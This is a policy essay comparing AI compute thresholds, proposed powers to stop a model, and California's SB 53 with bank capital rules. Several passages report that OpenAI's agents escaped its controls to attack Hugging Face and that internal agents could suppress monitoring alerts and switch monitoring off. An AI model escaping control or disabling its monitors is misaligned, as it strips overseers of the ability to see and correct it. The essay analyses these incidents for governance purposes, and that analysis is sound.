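The EU has two provisions that California lacks. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, which makes the threshold more like a backstop. Developers can also try to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, which makes it less like one.

A bank can't escape the leverage ratio by showing that its assets are safe, but a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 training operations can contest its classification. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines say the developer should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and strongly advise it to describe the model's design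 and training as well. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call into question the presumption created by the compute threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when it tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

The developer normally has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, which is different from showing that it is safe. The Commission expects the level of the most advanced models to rise, so a model that fails to qualify for the exception this year might qualify in two years without becoming any less dangerous. The forecasts are also a weak point. The guidelines allow developers to base them on scaling analyses, which usually predict a model's abilities from its compute and similar quantities,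 so if compute is misleading about a particular model, the forecast may be misleading in the same way.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, training compute only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, therefore still formally belongs in the category if it matches the most advanced models. In practice, its developer has no agreed test for determining whether it does and no duty to notify anyone.

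Designation is meant to fill this gap. But the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as Heim and Koessler summarise them, don't include weak safeguards. The Commission therefore couldn't designate a DeepSeek model on a finding like CAISI's alone, though it could if the model's capabilities or market impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the number of users should count even when a model is far from the frontier. A slight political bias does little harm in one conversation but could influence public debate if millions of people use the model. They propose that developers above a certain size report their monthly user numbers to the regulator. But they think wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.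 Designating models by number of users would therefore bring in some popular models below the compute threshold, but mostly because of harms other than catastrophe.

Designation differs from a bank's backstop mainly because somebody has to suspect the model first. A bank calculates its leverage ratio every quarter whether or not its supervisor is worried. The Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and either way it needs evidence that the developer had no duty to collect. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons, so a mistaken designation can be reversed.

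### Has the Commission used these powers?

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, since outsiders might not hear about a rebuttal. Designations should be easier to see, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

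The powers are also new in practice. Around the start of enforcement in August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the scientific panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

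According to Mondaq, the Commission sent one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluations to developers including some of the most advanced. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The duty to publish these summaries begins at about 10^23 operations, so the second set probably reached some companies with no model above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Those requests concerned copyright and transparency, but they show that the Commission can contact developers below the threshold. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. An agency that used this power every year on a sample of models below the threshold would come much closer to providing a backstop than one that waited for an alert.

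### Should a backstop ever be the rule that binds?

Bank regulators agree that the leverage ratio should be a backstop to the risk-weighted ratio, but they disagree about how much less capital the leverage ratio should require. A bank needs enough capital to meet whichever rule requires more, which is called the binding rule.

Suppose a large American bank has $100bn of exposures with an average risk weight of 45%, and must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. The risk-weighted rule then requires $4.5bn of capital and a 5% leverage rule requires $5bn, so the leverage rule binds. The bank can replace safe bonds with riskier loans until its average risk weight reaches 50% without needing more capital. If the leverage rule were set at 4%, it would require only $4bn, so the risk-weighted rule would bind and every riskier loan would require more capital. The leverage rule would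 then bind only if the average risk weight fell below 40%.

Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman for supervision, objected to binding leverage limits for this reason in 2018. The "enhanced supplementary leverage ratio" added two percentage points to the 3% minimum for the parent companies of the most important American banks. The Federal Reserve and another banking agency proposed loosening it by replacing those two points with half of each bank's surcharge for systemic importance, so that the ratio would generally be a backstop rather than the binding rule.

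Hogan (2018), in *Strong, Simple Regulations Promote Financial Stability*, wanted leverage ratios to be the binding constraint instead. He accepted that a leverage rule treats safe and risky assets alike, but pointed out that a risk-weighted rule can do worse by giving a risky asset a low weight, as happened with mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis. He compared 53 large American bank holding companies at the height of that crisis. Those with higher leverage ratios had less volatile share prices in the following quarter, while those with higher risk-weighted ratios had slightly more volatile ones. The comparison covers one quarter of one crisis, and it can't show how banks would behave if a leverage limit were their binding constraint, which was what worried Quarles.

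The agencies returned to the idea in 2025 and issued a final rule in November. It sets the addition for parent companies at half of their surcharge, so a parent company with a 2% surcharge now faces a requirement of 3% + 1% = 4% instead of 5%. For the banks they own, the requirement fell from 6% to at most 4%. The agencies said that the old rule had discouraged low-risk activities, such as trading in government bonds, and that they wanted the leverage requirement to be a backstop again. Quarles's view therefore prevailed, at least in the United States, though the decision doesn't settle who was right about the next crisis.

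Exceptions may stop a backstop from working, even though a loose limit can still work. GlobalCapital's *Leverage is in the eye of the beholder* discusses an earlier US Treasury proposal to exclude cash and US government bonds from the leverage ratio. Germany could then ask why its own government bonds should count, and later its mortgage bonds, and supervisors would lose a figure they can compare across countries. Each exception also requires a judgement that an asset is safe, which the leverage ratio was meant to avoid. The EU's rebuttal procedure raises the same problem for a compute threshold.

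### A filter or a limit with its own force

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that they never promised more than a first filter. That is all Heim and Koessler wanted, and it is why they approve of the rebuttal procedure. They also expect other laws to deal with much of what the filter misses. Negligence and criminal law, for example, should apply regardless of compute, although mostly after the harm is done.

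Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the practical case for such a filter. Without one, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that almost certainly pose no catastrophic risk, and many startups couldn't afford them. The article is about catching dangerous abilities when they first appear, and it assumes this will happen in the models trained with the most compute. That assumption was safer before GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. The article also explicitly leaves open what to do once the same abilities spread to smaller models.

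This defence is coherent, but it means giving up the comparison with the leverage ratio. A legislator who uses a compute threshold as a filter still needs another way to catch dangerous models that fall below it or pass their tests by mistake.

People who want a simple limit that binds on its own base their case on those mistakes. Hogan makes this argument for banks. In AI, Christoph's proposed cap on total compute would be such a limit, as would a rule that halts training above a certain size. The best argument for such a limit comes, surprisingly, from Heim and Koessler, who warn that evaluations may miss many dangerous models. If so, a reassuring test is a poor reason to remove every precaution, especially when the developer ran the test. The opposing argument is that many large models may be harmless, and a limit that applies regardless of test results burdens all of them permanently.

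### Where to put the threshold

The banking dispute suggests that a backstop should be set so that it prevents the detailed rule's worst failures but leaves ordinary cases to that rule. The right number for an AI compute threshold therefore depends on what happens when a model crosses it.

If crossing the threshold only starts an evaluation, the threshold should be low. In the earlier example, lowering it so that it misses two dangerous models instead of ten reduces the number that go undetected from 28 to about 22. Even the lowest threshold can't bring that number below 20, because the evaluators miss a fifth of the dangerous models they test.

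Reducing the number of dangerous models that escape to below 20 requires either better evaluations or safeguards that stay in place when evaluators find nothing, such as strong protection against theft. Those safeguards cost money even when the model is harmless, so they should have a second, higher compute threshold. Suppose 60 of the 100 dangerous models are above it. The safeguards then cover the 12 of these that evaluators miss, and the number that escape falls from about 22 to about 10. This estimate overstates the benefit, because general safeguards are weaker than ones designed for an identified danger, and protection against theft doesn't stop a developer's own customers from misusing the model. The second threshold would also have to rise as training runs grow, or it would eventually cover ordinary models.

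Heim and Koessler come close to accepting such a design. They say that stricter requirements should generally have higher thresholds, and they would let compute alone determine some requirements if the threshold were high enough to affect only a few wealthy companies. Their example is a duty on the largest cloud companies to check who their customers are. The EU's threshold of 10^25 currently triggers both the evaluations and the duty to protect the model from theft. A legislature that set separate thresholds could lower the one for evaluations without requiring every developer above it to pay for the same security.

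## Limits that stop a model instead of starting an inquiry

No compute threshold now in law forbids training a large model. Proposed bans take two forms. A cap would stop every training run above a set amount of compute, while an emergency power would let the government stop a particular model because it looks dangerous.

Of the two, the cap is more like a leverage limit, but it would be stricter. A bank at its leverage limit can lend more if it raises more capital, but a developer under a cap of 10^26 operations could do nothing to qualify for a larger training run, however good its safeguards were. Christoph's tradable permits are closer to a leverage limit than the cap is, because a developer can buy more of them.

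### Capping training compute

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call for a worldwide cap, which they name a "Compute Pause Button". One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. The cap is meant to prevent uncontrollably powerful models from being built, so it has to work before there is a model to test. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main criterion because such tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They also consider finer measures of hardware, such as the speed of the connections between chips, too complicated and variable for a clear rule.

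This explains why the limit should be a compute figure, but not which figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two that existing proposals use as thresholds for closer scrutiny: 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. The second would not enforce the first, because a cluster of that capacity, the size of xAI's in Memphis in 2024, performs 10^25 operations in about three days. A cluster a tenth the size, well within the limit, would need only a month. Limiting cluster size slows a large run, but to stop it regulators would also have to limit its duration.

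A more defensible cap might be the size of the largest model that people have already used widely without a catastrophe. Existing models would stay legal, and the cap would forbid only training runs larger than anyone has experience with.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcing the cap to collecting income tax. Governments would write the rules, prevent most violations in advance, much as employers withhold tax from wages, and audit afterwards. Governments would also track advanced chips from the factory onwards, make sellers check their customers, and limit chip production and exports. Some chips could have a built-in limit on operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these measures, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

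Existing export controls show how hard the tracking is. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, was accused of helping to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. US Commerce Department agents had been investigating the company for months when the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not put it on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. A week earlier, Commerce had issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A global cap would need better tracking than this, including in countries whose governments would like their own developers to exceed it.

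Revising the cap would be harder still. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel do it quickly, using broad capability tests to measure how much compute a given level of performance now takes. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and a developer matches the best existing model with 2.5 × 10^25. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the panel would have to cut the cap fourfold. Lowering a cap makes it illegal to do what a company was doing lawfully the month before, possibly in a data centre it built for the purpose, whereas lowering a trigger only means that more companies file reports. The panel would therefore come under great pressure not to lower the cap.

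If it did, the cap would slow progress without stopping it. Training runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, which together equal a 15-fold increase in compute each year. A fixed cap would end the fivefold growth for developers that have reached it. Measured in factors of ten, their progress would continue at about 40% of its former pace, or less if researchers need ever-larger runs to find more efficient methods. Developers could also still let their models reason for longer.

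The strongest objection is that these limits would also stop safe models. A cap of 10^25 would have forbidden dozens of models by mid-2025, none of which has caused a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that each model a cap stops would have brought society $5bn of benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The cap is then worth having if more than one in 2,000 of the forbidden models would cause a catastrophe. A risk of one in 100 would easily justify the cap and a risk of one in a million would not, but there is no record of past disasters to show which estimate is closer. Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that $5bn is too high, because a pause delays most of the benefits without destroying them.

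### Powers to stop one model

An emergency power avoids most of those false alarms because officials look at each model separately. Three American proposals from 2026 include such a power. Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its terms.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
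| **Danger** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn of damage | The same figures, from a single incident | "Severe harm", with no figure |
| **Evidence** | A foreseeable, imminent risk | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Substantial evidence of present or imminent harm, if a court is to uphold the order |
| **Who decides** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce | A senior official named in the law, then a court |
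| **When the model stops** | After the judge's order | When the developer receives the order | Immediately |
| **Role of the courts** | Must agree first | Can review the order only once it is final | The government must apply to one within 72 hours |

Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors therefore agree almost exactly on how much harm would justify stopping a model. They also list similar causes, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control, though the FRONTIER Act's list is longer. Their main disagreement is over whether the model stays in use while the facts are uncertain. Anthropic's draft keeps it in use until a judge is convinced, while the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to stop it before arguing the case.

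The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order, then a final one. The Secretary can issue the provisional order before completing a technical assessment, and can skip the usual warning to the developer if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

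An order can cover training and internal use as well as release, or it can be as narrow as a ban on one group of customers. It also applies to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. Violations cost up to $10m a day, and deliberate ones can bring up to ten years in prison. However, the Secretary can use this power only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, not on a smaller model that proved just as dangerous.

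A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but cannot challenge a provisional one until a final order follows. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. ARI's 72-hour deadline protects developers much better without delaying the initial stop. The order stays in force while the court considers it, but lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period. ARI's weakness is that "severe harm" has no clear meaning until a statute defines it.

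A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would pay up to $20m a day for defying an emergency order. The bill followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but might not have covered it, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that a company offers to others.

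### The forecast behind the harm figure

A threshold of "more than 50 deaths" is harder to apply than one of "more than 10^26 operations", though it sounds as definite. A developer can count operations, but the deaths haven't happened, so an official has to estimate how likely it is that someone will misuse the model or that it will escape, and how much harm would follow.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people and otherwise does no harm. The expected number of deaths is 100, but the most likely number is zero. Whether this is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths depends on how small a chance counts under the law. The FRONTIER Act specifies only that the risk must be "material", so two judges who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether to stop the model.

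The FRONTIER Act is also unclear about timing. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, even if the disaster is a year away. But a judge might decide that the disaster itself has to be close, which would make the power of little use against a slow project to build a biological weapon.

The Hugging Face attack would have been a difficult case under either reading. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that none of the recent AI incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars of damage. Anyone who wanted to stop the models involved would have had to base their case on what the agents might do next. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticises the FRONTIER Act because developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody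 was hurt, but the government could act only on very large harms.

According to Business Today, Anthropic's wording mirrors California's SB 53, which uses such figures to define the risks developers must plan for. A rough forecast is enough for planning, but to stop a model, the government would have to defend its forecast against a company that knows the model better and could lose a lot of money.

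Anthropic itself has described a test that would be easier to apply. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Evaluators could give evidence on both without predicting a number of deaths, although the law would still need to define "dangerous" and "insufficient".

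### The June 2026 suspension

The government has already stopped two models without any such law. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Anthropic blocked access for all users. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic says that access stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Reuters and AFP (in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*) also report that the government forced a suspension of nearly three weeks.

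The Cato Institute says the administration gave no public explanation. The Institute for Law & AI, another think tank, says a vulnerability prompted the decision, and that whether it was wise depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes. If the vulnerability was as serious as officials thought, it was valuable that they could act at once. But the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and without published reasons outsiders couldn't tell whether it had stopped a dangerous model or punished a company it disliked. The Institute for Law & AI calls the episode a "de facto licensing regime" and considers a federal statute urgent.

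The June episode would have gone differently under each of the three proposals. Anthropic's draft would have required a judge's order before the models went offline. ARI's would have let the government act on 12 June but required it to go to court by 15 June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the whole 18-day episode could have taken place under one provisional order, which can last 45 days, without involving a court. Anthropic would have received reasons and a chance to be heard, and congressional committees would have received a copy of the order within three days. The public might have learned nothing until the episode ended, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders and decisions to rescind an order, but not provisional orders.

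The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model as an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but they could still impose them by giving a different reason, such as keeping a useful technology from a rival country.

ARI also claims more broadly that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This would be more troubling than a single suspension, but ARI names no blocked release and cites no evidence, and there appears to be no independent confirmation. The June case doesn't establish the claim, because those models were already available. Officials may be asking developers to wait under the voluntary arrangement for early access to new models, which would be hard to see from outside.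 Without documented cases, the claim remains an allegation by a group that wants Congress to replace official discretion with ARI's blueprint.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal department and officer from suspending a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. He also worries that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. The June suspension supports his comparison with today, since the government didn't need a judge then. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the matter, because it lost nearly three weeks of sales.

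Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable. CNA quotes him as calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Requiring a judge is defensible because it makes it harder for officials to use a safety law against a company for political reasons. The process doesn't have to be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so. But the government would need its evidence ready by then, and the draft gives independent evaluators up to 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger.

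ARI's sequence of an immediate stop followed by a quick court hearing looks better than either bill's. The immediate stop limits the harm a dangerous model can do while a judge reviews the case, and the quick hearing limits the harm officials can do before a judge reviews their decision.

After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The changes Cimino described mainly concern which state laws would survive. For instance, he wanted to make clearer that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut down its own model.

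### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, was rewriting the bill, H.R. 9925. On 19 November she released a summary of her changes, which would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared. Lau and colleagues report that Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, had not signed on, and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

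The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year. No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft or a bill based on ARI's blueprint. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic objected, among other things, to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

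Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches and even for bans on superintelligence, but warns that a divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

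## Laws that make developers publish a safety framework and follow it

While Congress debates who may stop a dangerous model, California, New York and Illinois have chosen much milder publish-and-follow laws, which require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company writes the framework, which may be as detailed as any government rulebook, with capability tiers, tests and safeguards. The state mostly decides which subjects the framework must cover, and can fine the company for not following it.

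California passed the first such law, SB 53, in September 2025. An earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to consider any unreasonable risk of causing critical harm and to describe in detail when they would shut a model down completely, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group to design a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 has no shutdown duty, and Ifrah Law reads it as requiring large developers to "simply develop and commit to their own plan".

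SB 53 gives developers more freedom than Basel II gave banks. Banks supplied the estimates but had to put them into a formula they didn't set, while developers make the estimates and also decide how to act on them.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a framework only from "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500m. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects it must address. Five are about the danger itself:

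- the thresholds for deciding that a model has dangerous capabilities;
- the safeguards that follow from those assessments;
- the review of both before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers.

The other five are the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, and how the developer will update the framework.

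The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors can apparently satisfy the law by saying so. The framework covers catastrophic risks, defined with the same figures for casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. The incident that causes the harm must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The list omits harmful manipulation, the EU Code's fourth compulsory risk.

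The framework is one of four documents that the law requires:

| Document | Who writes it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least once a year |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
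| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

A smaller developer's transparency report gives facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but nothing about danger. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how involved outside evaluators were. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

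If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1m per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500m a year, and far less for the richest developers. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer that breaks the same promise for ten models might owe one fine or ten. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines.

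The fines also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would need another law to punish it for breaking either rule.

### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, and the second is a loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

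It is unclear whether these definitions cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1bn, so only the fourth definition could apply. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, but the state would have to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI and not just by finding a technical flaw. OpenAI could also argue that a test of hacking ability was designed to provoke this sort of behaviour.

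A later discovery fits the definition better. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Attorney General says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Someone would still have to decide whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer makes that judgement first.

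OpenAI itself thinks the law has a gap here. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to add rules to SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description.

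### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time than SB 53 does to report incidents, and it punishes repeat offenders more heavily. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had happened. Fines reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers.

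Illinois' SB 315 differs in requiring a yearly outside audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also included annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, but the final text has none. According to the California Assembly analysis, the 2030 date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether a developer complied with its own safety protocols, not whether those protocols were strong enough.

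### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Laws like these may look like the approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend, which starts with broad principles and adds rules later. Their recommendation relies on assumptions about risks, incentives and the regulator's judgement. They also assume that many safety practices are still at an early stage, that developers are best placed to improve them, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

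There are good reasons to avoid writing test protocols into a statute. If safety practices are immature, a detailed rule written today is likely to make every developer adopt a method that will soon look poor. If developers will be the ones to find better methods, the law should leave them room to try. Companies that train frontier models can also afford lawyers to work out what a vague duty means.

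Besides a well-staffed regulator, the recommendation requires that the principles be mandatory and that third parties help oversee how developers apply them. Schuett and colleagues also want the level of detail to vary by requirement. Some requirements could be specific from the start, as SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is.

SB 53 lacks the main part of the recommendation, a principle that developers must meet. Under a law that says "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", a regulator can tell a developer that its precautions are not good enough. SB 53's preamble says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but its operative sections never require due care. The recommendation also depends on having an official judge whether a developer's practices are adequate, and California has given no official that job.

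Even a sound principle can fail if nobody enforces it in time. Before 2008, Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on eleven broad principles, one of which required firms to keep adequate financial resources. The mortgage bank Northern Rock arguably violated that principle before it suffered a run in September 2007, and the Authority's own review found that it had supervised the bank badly.

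California's law also does little to carry out the second half of the recommendation, which is to move towards rules later. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern only which models and companies the law covers. Nobody has to report on which safety practices have matured enough to become compulsory, so the legislature would have to consider that on its own initiative.

### A promise that the developer can rewrite

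A large developer must follow its framework but can change it at any time. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and even a poor justification meets the requirement. A developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the weaker version on 31 March. The Act does not say which version the developer has to follow between 1 and 31 March.

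The best-known change of 2026 was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer.

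That is a serious argument, and other developers could also make it. But it also weighs against relying on publish-and-follow laws, because a company that would pause if its rivals did needs a rule that binds its rivals, and SB 53 holds each company only to its own promises.

SB 53 probably never covered the promise to pause. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the California law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its ambitious commitments in a document it can abandon without legal consequences, and use more cautious wording in the one the state can enforce.

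In April 2025, before SB 53 existed, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and it would have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause means OpenAI could lower its safeguards without breaking or rewriting its framework.

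The freedom to revise also lets developers improve their frameworks quickly, as OpenAI is trying to do after the Hugging Face attack. If the company had needed a regulator's approval for every change, the old rules would have stayed in force longer. A law could, for example, let developers tighten a framework at once but make them announce any loosening 60 days before it takes effect. The regulator would still have to decide how to treat revisions that do some of both, but the public could at least object before a release.

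### The first alleged breach

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

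OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, though the company had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

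OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the test and decided that the model had passed. That doesn't prove its interpretation was wrong, and a court could settle the question. The Act excuses a misleading statement if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. If a judge agreed with the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI's good faith would presumably affect only the size of the fine.

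The dispute also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises outside evaluators 20 days with every new model but gives them 15. It has broken its framework and can be fined. Another promises "testing appropriate to the risk", spends three days on it, and will almost certainly avoid a fine. The first developer tested more, but its lawyers will probably advise it to copy the second's wording. Because the frameworks are public, customers and journalists can still put some pressure on companies that write vague ones.

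The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public outcome had followed by early December 2026.

### What California has enforced

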